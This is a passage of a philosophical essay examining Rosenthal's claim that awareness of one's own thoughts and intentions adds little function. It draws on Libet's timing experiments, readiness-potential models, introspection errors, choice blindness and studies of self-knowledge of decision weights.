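The usual explanation of how the plans work also fits his view. According to *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, forming the plan makes the situation easier to notice and links it in the mind to the action. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* says the behaviour then occurs automatically when the situation arises. The passenger might see the supermarket and get up while thinking about something else.

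The wording of the plan may matter too, since plans in the if-then form work better. But an experiment on mental practice gives limited evidence that rehearsal doesn't depend entirely on words. In *The comparison between motor imagery and verbal rehearsal*, 30 people learned a sequence of six foot movements. For five weeks, ten imagined making the movements, ten silently repeated the names of the positions, and ten did neither. Those who imagined the movements gained significantly more speed than those who did neither, and those who repeated the names tended to gain more too. Both groups that rehearsed presumably knew they were rehearsing, so the experiment can't show what that knowledge added.

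A defender of Baumeister and colleagues might reply that nobody could make a detailed plan or rehearse a dive without being aware of doing it. But Anna's plan to drive to the paint shop at two would be an exception if she made it the way Rosenthal describes. Even if some planning always comes with awareness, the awareness might still contribute nothing, because, as Rosenthal points out, whatever produces a certain kind of behaviour may also make the intention behind it conscious.

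Baumeister and colleagues challenge sceptics to run their experiments without relying on conscious thought, for example when they give instructions or ask for consent. This is a fair challenge to someone who thinks conscious thoughts do nothing. But Rosenthal thinks that participants understand the instructions and act on them. He doubts only that being aware of their understanding adds much.

### Libet's clock

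If an intention starts an action before the person becomes aware of it, the awareness can't have helped start that action. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) tried to measure the order of these events. Students watched a spot of light circling a small screen every 2.56 seconds, and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. The experimenters encouraged them to let the urge come by itself, without planning when to move. After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

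Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that comes before voluntary movements. The researchers measured it by averaging the recordings from 40 movements at a time. Libet (1999) reports in *Do We Have Free Will?* that when the students had not planned when to move, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and they reported becoming aware of wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. When they had done some rough planning, the readiness potential began about 1,050 milliseconds before, but they still reported becoming aware at about 200.

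To check the reports, the researchers asked the students to time faint pulses on the skin, and their answers were about 50 milliseconds too early. If they made the same error about their urges, they became aware of the urges only 150 milliseconds before moving, about 400 milliseconds after the readiness potential began. The 1983 experiment had only five students with usable data, but in all five the readiness potential began before the reported urge.

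The psychologists Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer refined the experiment in 1999 by letting people choose which hand to move. They measured the lateralised readiness potential, which is the additional activity on the side of the brain opposite the hand that is about to move. It began earlier when people reported becoming aware earlier, but the ordinary readiness potential did not. This suggests that people become aware of something closer to a decision to move a particular hand than to a general preparation for movement. The lateralised potential still began before the reported awareness.

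Rosenthal suggests that the person's intention starts the movement and becomes conscious a little later, whereas many readers concluded that the brain decides before the person does. The students could report only when they became aware of the intention, so their reports don't show when it began. Rosenthal's suggestion fits his theory that an intention and the thought that makes it conscious are separate states, and that the thought may take time to arise.

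One detail of the 1983 experiment supports him more directly. Three of the five students said a few of their movements surprised them because they had moved without first noticing any urge or intention. They may have forgotten a brief urge, but if not, they moved voluntarily without a conscious intention.

### Calling off a movement

Even on these figures, people become aware of wanting to move before they move. Libet thought this left them about 100 milliseconds to veto the movement. The last 50 milliseconds are too late, because the brain's motor area is already activating the nerve cells in the spinal cord. His participants said they sometimes felt an urge and suppressed it. In a separate test, they prepared to move at an agreed time and then cancelled the movement 100 to 200 milliseconds beforehand.

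Libet recognized that the decision to veto an urge might also begin unconsciously. He answered that the veto is a form of control, which differs from merely becoming aware of the urge, and may not need an unconscious process to produce it. He allowed that the factors behind the veto might develop unconsciously without determining whether the person vetoes the urge.

Rosenthal replies that Libet has no evidence that the veto lacks an earlier cause in the brain. If an intention to move can occur before it becomes conscious, so can an intention not to move. The two could then compete, and the stronger could win before the person was aware of either. Rosenthal doesn't show that this happens, but Libet needs the veto to be an exception to the pattern he found for the urge to move, and he gives no independent reason to think it is.

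Later work suggests that the time for a conscious veto is even shorter. Uithol and Schurger (2016), in *Reckoning the Moment of Reckoning in Spontaneous Voluntary Movement*, describe an experiment in which a computer detected the readiness potential as it occurred and signaled people to stop. They could no longer stop if the signal came less than about 200 milliseconds before the movement, which is roughly when Libet's participants first noticed their urge to move. However, people need time to see and react to a signal, so they might be able to stop a little later if the decision to stop were their own.

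### Whether the brain signal is a decision

Libet and Rosenthal both assume that something starts the movement when the readiness potential begins. *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) gives a different explanation of the readiness potential, which depends on how researchers average the recordings.

Suppose a river floods a village whenever it rises above a wall. Its level varies by chance from hour to hour but never jumps. If you line up the hours before each of 40 floods and average the levels at each hour, the average will rise smoothly towards the top of the wall. It rises only because you chose stretches that ended in a flood, and a river that is about to flood is usually already high. The rise therefore doesn't show that something set off each flood at the point where the average began to climb.

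In the model, brain activity *x* changes over each short interval Δ*t* by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise,

where *I* is a weak constant push towards moving and *k* is a leak that pulls high activity back down. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, use values of 0.11 for *I*, 0.5 for *k* and 0.298 for the threshold. Without noise, *x* would level off where the push and the leak balance, at 0.11/0.5 = 0.22, and the person would never move. The experimenter's request to move at some point keeps activity fairly close to the threshold, and a chance fluctuation determines when it gets there.

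Rosenthal himself co-wrote a short paper supporting this approach. In *Neural Antecedents of Spontaneous Voluntary Movement*, Schurger, Mylopoulos and Rosenthal (2016) say that the build-up until about 200 milliseconds before the movement may be fluctuating background noise rather than the result of a decision. They cite recordings from human scalps and from single nerve cells in rats.

This weakens Rosenthal's 2008 argument, which identified the readiness potential with an intention that was not yet conscious. If the brain commits to moving only about 200 milliseconds before the movement, and people become aware of wanting to move 150 to 200 milliseconds before it, the lag between commitment and awareness shrinks from 400 milliseconds to 50 at most. Libet's clock can't reliably measure a difference that small. An intention might still occur before it becomes conscious, but these experiments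 no longer give much reason to think so.

The noise explanation may also be incomplete. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues compared people who chose when to skip a long wait with people who skipped when told to. Brain activity became more consistent from trial to trial before the freely chosen actions. The accumulator model could reproduce this only if the noise decreased beforehand, so something more systematic than a random fluctuation may precede a free choice.

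Gavenas and colleagues tested awareness without asking anyone to read a clock. Their 24 participants waited about three seconds and then pressed a key whenever they liked. On some trials a tone signalled that they should not press, and they then said whether they had been preparing to press when it sounded. If the readiness potential marked the start of an intention that people could report, it should have been larger before the tone when they said they had been preparing. The data instead favoured no difference by a factor of about 11. A clear readiness potential appeared only when people could not stop themselves in time.

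The researchers then simulated several explanations. In the best-fitting model, people judge whether they were preparing from their brain activity just *after* the tone. If so, some of the awareness they report may arise because they were asked. But all the models fit equally well if people base their answers on brain activity unrelated to the readiness potential. This is a real possibility, because another brain rhythm did differ before the tone according to what people later reported.

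### From moving a finger to going to a concert

Ben decides on Saturday to borrow his neighbour's car and drives it on Sunday. Even if he became aware of that decision 400 milliseconds after making it, he would have about a day in which the awareness could help. Libet's experiment did not test whether awareness helps over such a long interval. Baumeister and colleagues complain that Libet excluded the normal uses of conscious thought by telling people not to plan.

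Libet thought his results might nevertheless apply to all voluntary acts. He distinguished deliberating about what to do from the final intention to "act now", and pointed out that the final intention became conscious at about the same time whether or not people had planned roughly when to move. He compared his results to Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, which holds for all electrons. But electrons are all alike, whereas deciding when to flex a finger, with nothing at stake, may be quite unlike deciding to take your mother to a concert. Even if Libet is right about the moment when Ben turns the key, the decision that led him to get into the car came much earlier.

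Before any readiness potential began, the students had also agreed to take part and to move at some point. *The performance of mind* argues that this conscious intention started the process and that only awareness of its exact timing came late.

Rosenthal could point out that Ben's intention also persists overnight. Ben isn't aware of it while he sleeps or for much of Sunday morning, but it still leads him to his neighbour's door. If someone invites him to dinner on Sunday, he can decline because he thinks he will be at a concert. That thought is about where he will be, not about his intention.

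Awareness of his intention is more clearly useful to Ben if he is likely to forget it. On Saturday evening he might write himself a note because he thinks, "I mean to collect the key by four, but this is the sort of thing I forget." The thought that the key is next door would give him no reason to write the note. He needs to think about his intention and how easily he could forget it. People who write everything down out of habit could do without this thought, but others regularly use reminders because they know which intentions they are likely to forget. This is the sort of stable benefit that Rosenthal says is missing, though an experiment would have to show how much it helps.

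### Avoiding a word you have seen

In an experiment by the psychologist Larry Jacoby, people see a word such as "reason" and then have to complete "rea–" with a different word. They usually succeed if they saw the first word consciously. If it appeared too briefly for them to notice, or while their attention was elsewhere, they tend to complete the stem with the word they were supposed to avoid. Some writers have taken this to show that intentional action requires consciousness.

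Rosenthal answers that these people are carrying out their intention as best they can. They intend to avoid a word they saw, but they don't think they saw one. They are aware of their intention but don't consciously perceive the word, so the experiment can't show what awareness of an intention adds.

This answer is convincing, but Rosenthal's explanation of why people succeed when they do see the word raises a difficulty for his view. He says that their intention to follow the instructions interacts mainly with higher-order thoughts that they have seen the word. If so, those higher-order thoughts help people do the task. He could reply that the instruction is unusual because it refers to what the person has seen, and that he is discussing thoughts and intentions, not perceptions. But people often have to follow such instructions. For example, a witness who must tell a court only what she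 saw, not what she has since worked out, needs to know which of her beliefs came from seeing.

### Knowing what you did

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that a conscious intention does not cause the action it seems to cause. In his view, some other event in the brain causes both, and the conscious intention is a fallible sign that the action was ours. Awareness would then have a function even if it never started a movement, because people need to know what they have done.

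Rosenthal objects that the event that causes both could be the intention itself before it becomes conscious. He adds that an intention would carry the information about authorship even if it never became conscious, so Wegner still has to explain why it helps for that information to be conscious.

The first objection is good, although it relies on Libet's results as evidence for the order of events. The second is less convincing. An intention to turn on the tap specifies what to do rather than recording that you have done it, and information about authorship has to connect the action to you. But that connection need not involve awareness. The typists who took credit for the computer's corrections slowed down only after errors they had made themselves, so some process in them tracked their own mistakes more accurately than their reports did. Wegner's account is more convincing where the information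 has to reach other people, as when someone admits to having left the tap on, because that depends on what people can report.

### Intending without knowing it under hypnosis

The psychologists Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner apply higher-order thought theory to hypnosis. Their cold control theory holds that hypnotised people intend what they do but are not aware of intending it. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* gives the example of someone who hears a mosquito after a hypnotist suggests it. She intentionally imagines the buzzing, but it seems to happen by itself because she has no accurate thought that she intends it.

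Some hypnotic responses take effort. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. Highly hypnotisable people can reduce this delay after a suggestion that the words are meaningless. According to cold control theory, they deliberately use some strategy to ignore the words but don't realise they are doing so.

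If Dienes and Perner are right, people can carry out a fairly demanding intention without being aware of it. This supports Rosenthal's claim that intentions have their effects because of their content. It is stronger support than Libet's experiment provides, because awareness seems to be absent rather than just late. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* infers from Rosenthal's theory that awareness of intentions may also vary between people and situations.

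The main weakness is that researchers do not observe the unconscious intention and have to rely on people's reports of whether they meant to act. People might say what they think the hypnotist wants to hear. *Hypnotic suggestion versus sensory modulation of bodily awareness* found that people who tended to give socially desirable answers did not respond more strongly to suggestion, which counts against this possibility, although the study did not measure awareness of intentions.

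Hypnosis could also provide the comparison missing from the experiments on planning. Researchers could give highly hypnotisable people the same if-then plan either as an ordinary request or as a hypnotic suggestion, which they would carry out without feeling that they intended to. Awareness would have an added function if people forgot the plan more often after the suggestion, or coped less well when something got in the way, such as the bus no longer stopping at the supermarket. If they did equally well both ways and were equally motivated, that would support Rosenthal's view that people don't need to know what they intend to do it well.

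## What errors of introspection show about the role of awareness

Rosenthal also has indirect evidence that people can choose rationally without any help from awareness. It comes from the mistakes they make when they explain their choices. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. People are often wrong about which thoughts and desires led to their choices.
2. So the thoughts they are aware of having are not the ones that guided those choices.
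3. So awareness is not what makes such choices rational.

Suppose Anna picks a pale green at the paint shop. She says she picked it because it is washable, but she was really drawn to it because it looks like her grandmother's kitchen, where she was happy. The choice may still suit her well. If so, it suits her because of a desire she never mentioned, and her belief that the paint is washable had nothing to do with it.

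### Stockings and swinging cords

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report the best-known evidence of errors of introspection in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone said no when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered.

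In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Memorising "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such questions, the word pairs doubled the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said, for example, that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. Some of them may have been right, because about half of those who gave an expected answer would presumably have given it anyway. The results show that the students as a group left out an influence, but not which of them were mistaken.

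Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by judging which causes seem plausible, not by introspection. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. This would explain why people answer questions about their choices so readily.

The studies can't show how often people make these mistakes in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected them. They add that they picked badly, and that most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review of earlier research is selective and that their own data may reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted. For example, someone who has just told an interviewer which stockings are best may feel obliged to name something good about them.

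The stockings study poses a further problem for Rosenthal's argument. Being on the right is no reason to think that a pair is better made, so the shoppers' choice did not come from rational thinking they were unaware of. Nisbett and Wilson suggest it may have come from the habit of looking at everything before choosing. For his third step, Rosenthal needs cases in which people think rationally and then misreport how they did it.

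Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When participants were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. They typically had the idea within 45 seconds, and said that it had just dawned on them. One participant, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, and all of them credited that instead, although it had not helped.

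The moving cord was relevant to the problem, and people seem to have used it without knowing they had. This fits Rosenthal's view that thoughts can lead to one another because of their content. But once people had the idea of a pendulum, they were aware of it, and they then had to find a weight, tie it on and time the swing. Maier's experiment can't show whether they would have done this as well without being aware of the idea.

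### Swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individual people in a mistake. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

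Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 percent. Interviewing them afterwards and letting them pick out photographs that might have been swapped raised the total to no more than 26 percent. They did no better when the two faces were less alike. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 percent believed they would notice such a swap. The researchers call the effect choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, also found it for the taste of jam and the smell of tea. People detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

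Some participants explained a choice they had never made by praising a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their real choice. One said he liked the woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Independent raters found explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people confabulate in ordinary cases too. But the explanations would also sound alike if people were simply describing what they liked about the face in front of them, whether or not they had chosen it.

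These results are weaker evidence than they might seem about what people are aware of *while* choosing. A participant might think "I like her smile", be fully aware of thinking it, point to the photograph, and then forget the thought when the experimenter hands him a different photograph. Or he might come to prefer the new face once he sees it. His explanation would then be right about what he likes now and wrong only in assuming that he had liked it all along. Johansson and colleagues do not doubt that people can form detailed intentions, and they expect most participants would have noticed the swaps if asked to look for them.

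### Being wrong about causes and being wrong about thoughts

Rosenthal's second step doesn't follow from his first, because people can be aware of a desire without knowing what it caused. Anna might be aware that she wants washable paint and that she likes the colour of her grandmother's kitchen, and be wrong only about which of these made her pick the green. The desire that guided her choice would then have been conscious. Similarly, the position of the stockings may have influenced shoppers' choices by making the last pair seem softer. A shopper who said "this one is softer" would then have reported her judgement correctly and been wrong only about what caused it.

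Some of the research that Nisbett and Wilson review concerns people's present states. In a 1967 experiment, people who feared snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds were not their heartbeat. But when asked how frightened of snakes they were, they gave no sign of being less afraid. They may have concluded, without being aware of it, that they were braver than they had thought. Alternatively, how close people go to a snake may simply be a better measure of small changes in fear than what they say about it.

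In another experiment, students wrote essays against their own opinions while believing they had freely chosen to, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. They then said they had held the new opinion a week earlier, although they had reported a different one at the time. So they could say what they now thought but did not know it had changed. On the whole, this research gives more reason to distrust what people say about the causes and history of their thoughts than what they say about the thoughts themselves.

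### How well people know their own priorities

One way to find out how often people are right, even about causes, is to compare what mattered in their choices with what they say mattered. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films. The options had nine attributes, which for the homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A computer model estimated from the choices how much weight each person had given to each attribute, and the participants then reported the weights they thought they had used.

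The correlation between each person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in a second and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when such people were excluded. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their predictions averaged 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

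People knew less about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had given equal weight to every attribute they cared about. Between 35 and 47 percent described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing.

Participants could have done this well just by noticing what they had chosen, without any special knowledge of their own minds. To check, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for working out the weights. These observers did fairly well, but their average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants must have had some information that the observers lacked.

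Some of the ignorance that earlier researchers found may have come from their methods. According to Morris and colleagues, studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up, but only 40 percent of the participants in the new studies did this. Under that assumption, someone who had looked only at size, and said so, could have seemed badly mistaken. Morris and colleagues let people report their weights in several forms to suit different ways of choosing. They also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which may have helped, though there was no comparison group without this instruction. There is little evidence on whether training improves this kind of self-knowledge. *Cognitive training increases sensitivity to internal uncertainty during decision-making* concerns judgements about the direction of moving dots, and recognising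 when one is unsure about dots is very different from knowing why one prefers a house.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, used a similar method and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their participants chose 14 times among three imaginary high schools. Across four studies, the average correlation between the weights people stated and the weights inferred from their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Because 14 choices allow only a rough estimate of anyone's weights, even perfect self-knowledge would have produced a correlation below 1. In the first study, the correlation was 0.52 for real participants and 0.79 for simulated participants who knew their weights exactly.

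The two sets of figures measure different things. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who gave it more weight than others did also reported giving it more weight. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person knew which attributes mattered most to them. A mother might know that she cares more about graduation rates than about other parents' ratings, without knowing whether she cares about graduation rates more than other mothers do.

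A student thesis on food choices by Farber (2026) found even less self-knowledge. Only 12.9 percent of its 471 participants named as most important the attribute that had mattered most in their choices. With nine attributes, guessing would have given about 11 percent. But each person made only 27 choices. Morris and colleagues had used 100 because they found from simulations that they needed a large number to measure one person's weights accurately. Some of Farber's participants may therefore have given reports that were more accurate than the estimates of their weights.

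People seem to know less about influences that give them no reason for their choice. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases, such as the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number one has just seen. The correlation between how much a bias affected people and how much they said it did was 0.3 to 0.45. The stockings example is probably typical of this kind of influence, if it is typical of anything, and not of how people weigh the size of a house against its kitchen.

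### Whether an unreliable gauge is worth having

The first step of Rosenthal's argument is true of some choices but describes others poorly. Even if people were wrong about themselves fairly often, awareness could still help them, just as a fuel gauge that sometimes sticks is better than none if the driver knows not to trust it for the last few miles.

In 16 to 21 percent of decisions in Cash and Oppenheimer's studies, the weights people stated pointed to a different school from the weights their choices revealed. They conclude that parents are likely to look for the wrong information and choose worse schools as a result. But the two sets of weights agreed about four times in five, with three schools to choose from. Some of that agreement was to be expected, since a school that is better in nearly every way ranks first on almost any weights. Even so, parents who have time to look up only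 two facts about each school will probably do better if they look up what they think they care about than if they pick facts at random.

The comparison with a gauge is less comforting if the errors are all in the same direction. If people tend to explain their choices by whatever sounds most reasonable, their explanations will be least accurate when their real motives are unreasonable, which is when they most need to know what those motives are. If Anna always attributes her distrust of the builder to his prices, she will never learn to give that distrust less weight.

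Rosenthal's third step also goes too far. When Anna misidentifies the desire that made her choose the green, her awareness of the wrong desire can't have made the choice good. This doesn't show what awareness contributes when people identify their reasons correctly. Rosenthal describes the evidence as indirect, and it does support his claim that people sometimes choose well while misunderstanding why. But he concludes that consciousness is "independent of the rational thinking that guides choices", and if the two were independent, people could hardly have reported their weights as well as they did.

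However, people could always be right about their own minds without benefiting from it. The participants who reported their weights correctly might have made the same choices had they been unaware of those weights. The studies of accuracy therefore remove some of the support for Rosenthal's view, but they don't show what his opponents need to show, that people who know their priorities choose better because they know them.

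### Knowing your own mind by interpreting it

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Carruthers argues that people make these mistakes because they know their own thoughts in much the same way as they know other people's. On his account, the mind has a single system for working out what anybody thinks, which evolved for understanding others. This system has no direct access to a person's own judgements, decisions and intentions, so it relies on what the person can perceive, feel or imagine, including their own behaviour, their circumstances, mental images and inner speech. Because it interprets this evidence quickly and unconsciously, people have the impression of knowing their thoughts directly.

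For example, Anna might hear herself say inwardly "no cricket, then", notice that she is looking for the car keys, and immediately think she is planning a trip to the paint shop. A shopper who has just pointed at the stockings on the right thinks she found them softer. On this theory, the shopper has ascribed a thought to herself the way people always do, but from misleading evidence. Her error isn't a breakdown in some inner sense that usually works.

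Carruthers can explain why the people who chose the homes knew their own weights better than the observers did, since they had more to interpret. Somebody choosing a home may have said to herself "far too small" a dozen times, and no observer could hear that. Morris and colleagues found that observers did no better when they were similar to the chooser in age, race and other such respects. This counts against the alternative that participants relied on beliefs about what people like them tend to want, but not against Carruthers, because inner speech is private however similar two people are.

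Morris and colleagues suggest a harder test of the self-interpretation account. Researchers could change how people choose with a subtle visual cue whose effect nobody would guess, then see whether people can report the change. If people could report it without having noticed anything from which to infer it, their accuracy would be difficult to explain as self-interpretation.

Rosenthal could accept much of Carruthers's account. On Rosenthal's view, awareness based on conscious inference can't make a thought conscious, but the interpreting Carruthers describes is unconscious, so the awareness it produces still can. Carruthers concludes, more radically, that there are no conscious judgements. But even if he is right about how people come to know their thoughts, that knowledge could still be useful. People also understand their friends by interpreting them, and though they often get them wrong,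 they get along with them much better than they would if they understood nothing about them.

### Awareness of a thought one does not have

Higher-order theory can describe confabulation simply as a false higher-order thought. Suppose Ben wants to go to the concert because he loves the music, but thinks he wants to go for his mother's sake. He seems to himself to have a generous desire because his higher-order thought represents him as having one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts this as a strength of such theories. They treat consciousness as how a person's mind appears to them and explain that appearance separately from the states that drive behaviour, so the two can differ.

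Philosophers distinguish mild errors, in which the higher-order state misdescribes a state the person is in, from radical ones, in which no such state exists (Kirkeby-Hinrup, 2022, *Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?*). Rosenthal thinks the line between them is arbitrary. We could say that Ben is aware of his desire to go to the concert but wrong about its motive, or that he is aware of a generous desire that doesn't exist. Kirkeby-Hinrup argues that such errors are likely if the brain produces conscious states, because information can be lost or distorted as it moves through the brain.

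Lane and Liang (2008), in *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation*, object that the theory is unclear about what it requires. Rosenthal seems in some passages to require both a first-order state and a higher-order thought about it, and in others only the higher-order thought. Their main concern is felt experience, so they consider whether the shoppers saw differences of colour and texture between identical stockings. If they did, the differences would have had to come from their higher-order thoughts. But Lane and Liang allow that the shoppers may have seen nothing unusual and merely been overconfident in their judgements. The problem is also less acute for thoughts than for sensations. It is strange to say that somebody has a vivid pain when no pain exists, but not very strange to say that somebody wrongly believes they want to please their mother.

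These cases help with the question of function because they rule out Rosenthal's usual explanation. When a conscious desire has some effect, he can attribute the effect to the desire's content. If Ben has no generous desire and only believes that he has one, the belief's effects can't be caused by the desire. Strictly speaking, these effects aren't an added function of awareness either, since there is no desire for awareness to add to. But if a false higher-order thought can influence people, a true one presumably can too.

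### Coming to want what you think you want

Dienes suggested to Rosenthal that because people believe their confabulations, a false thought about what they believe or want might influence what they think next. Higher-order thoughts would then play a significant part in thinking. Rosenthal replies that people seem to confabulate to make their beliefs and desires look well founded, to themselves or to others. He says this is typically "an ephemeral matter, with little impact on one's thoughts and desires", but cites no evidence that the effects fade quickly.

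Later experiments suggest that some of these errors last. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick and then had people choose again between the same faces. After a swap, people more often chose the face they had originally rejected, and they also rated it more attractive when they later judged each face separately.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked people about current political issues and secretly altered some of their answers to express the opposite view. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to argue for them. Both groups moved towards the views they had wrongly accepted as their own, and the change was still present a week later. It was considerably larger in the group that had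 given arguments. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, also identifies confabulated reasoning as an important contributor to the change.

When people like something more after choosing it, the preference may have formed while they were deciding rather than because they had chosen. Lee and Holyoak (2024) had people rate two options during each decision, before they reported their choice, and found that the ratings had already begun to move apart. But this can't explain what happened after the swaps. If choosing the blonde makes people like her more, their preferences should have shifted further away from the other woman, but they shifted towards her.

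Weak preferences are a more serious problem. Someone who finds two faces about equally attractive is more likely both to miss a swap and to choose differently the next time, whatever they believe about their first choice. Comparing unnoticed swaps with ordinary choices would therefore exaggerate the effect. The problem is smaller when comparing people who merely confirmed an altered answer with people who argued for it, provided both groups accepted the alterations about equally often.

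Rosenthal could say that the arguments caused the change in attitude. A person who defends a tax she had opposed has to think about its merits, and those thoughts are about the tax, not about herself. But she looked for arguments only because she believed she supported the tax. The people who gave no arguments also shifted somewhat, which suggests that the false belief had some influence of its own. Researchers could test this by asking another group to argue for the same view without making them think it was theirs. If that group changed their minds as much and for as long, the false belief would have added nothing beyond the arguments.

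If it did add something, Rosenthal would have to give up the claim that such effects are short-lived. He could still hold his more general position, that awareness has effects but not reliably good ones. A voter who ends up supporting a tax because somebody tampered with her questionnaire has gained nothing. But the same tendency may also operate when people are right about themselves. If Ben remembers that he decided on Saturday to borrow the car, and why, he may be less likely to dither on Sunday when the bus stop looks more convenient, which would be a benefit if the decision was a good one. Researchers could test for this benefit by leaving people's choices alone, reminding half of them what they had chosen and why, and comparing how often each half kept to a sensible plan when tempted to drop it.

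## Reports, social life and why thoughts become conscious at all

People tell one another what they think, want and intend, and others act on what they hear. If Ben tells his neighbour that he is thinking of borrowing her car on Sunday, she may leave the key out for him. Rosenthal holds that people can report a thought only if they are aware of having it. So Ben's awareness of his plan seems to have a useful effect.

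Rosenthal can accept this. On his theory, a report that one has a certain thought expresses a higher-order thought, and the thought that a remark expresses causes the remark. If so, Huxley was wrong that consciousness has no effects. But Rosenthal denies only that the effects amount to a stable benefit, and the effects of reports vary widely. People who say what they are thinking sometimes get to borrow a car, but they also sometimes start quarrels or reveal their position in negotiations. A few examples of either kind won't settle whether reporting one's thoughts helps on average.

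Many useful remarks are also not reports of thoughts. If Ben says "there's no 5:10 on Sundays", he expresses a belief about a train, whereas "I believe there's no 5:10 on Sundays" reports that belief. His neighbour will probably lend him the car either way, because she cares about the train. Awareness of one's thoughts is more likely to matter when the listener needs to know something about the speaker, such as what he intends or how far to trust him.

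### The noise of a train

Seli explains that even if researchers found that people never manage to plan anything together without being aware of their own thoughts, it wouldn't follow that the awareness helps them do it. The laws of physics don't allow a train to move without making noise, vibrating and warming up, yet the noise does nothing to move the train. In the same way, certain brain processes might always produce awareness that contributes nothing to them.

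Seli contrasts the train's noise with its shadow, which disappears in a tunnel while the train runs on as before. Nobody knows enough about the brain to say whether awareness is more like the noise or the shadow. If it is like the shadow, researchers might one day remove it and see whether anything else changes. They could not do this if it is like the noise, because removing it would interfere with the process that produces it, so they would need another way to find out what it does.

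Even if awareness adds nothing to the reasoning that produces it, it might help people deal with one another, and several writers have proposed that this is its function. Seli allows for this, since a property can have no effect in one process and still have effects in another, just as a noise that does nothing for a train can warn somebody at a level crossing.

### Knowing yourself in order to understand others

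According to Rosenthal, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argues that consciousness helps people make sense of behaviour. Suppose Anna goes quiet at dinner when her sister mentions money. Humphrey thinks she can explain her silence by her wish to avoid the subject only if that wish is conscious. She can then use this understanding of herself to explain other people's silences. Humphrey also thinks consciousness must have some such use, because a Darwinian has no other way to explain why it evolved.

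Rosenthal replies that Humphrey has the order wrong. On his account, Anna's attempt to explain her silence leads her to think that she wanted to avoid the subject, and that thought makes the wish conscious. Rosenthal may be right that the awareness doesn't come first. But if Anna explains her behaviour by having thoughts about her own wishes, then those thoughts contribute to the explanation, and Humphrey's view requires little more than that.

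Humphrey has a bigger problem if Carruthers is right that people interpret themselves with a system that evolved for interpreting others. Anna would then understand her own silence because she already understood other people's. Self-knowledge may still help her understand unusual motives that she has had and never seen in anyone else, but her understanding of people would not have begun with it.

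In 2010, the psychologists Roy Baumeister and E. J. Masicampo argued more broadly that conscious thought lets people combine ideas into sequences, such as sentences, stories and arguments, and imagine events that are not happening. They saw its main purpose as helping people take part in social and cultural life. Before Ben asks for the car, for example, he might imagine the conversation, remember that he scraped the door last time, and prepare an apology.

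This is surely useful, but nearly all of Ben's thoughts are about his neighbour and her car. Rosenthal can therefore attribute the thoughts' usefulness to their content, as he can with the if-then plans that help people reach their goals. The proposal may explain why humans need to imagine conversations, but it would take a further argument to show that they need to be aware of doing so.

### Telling other people how sure you are

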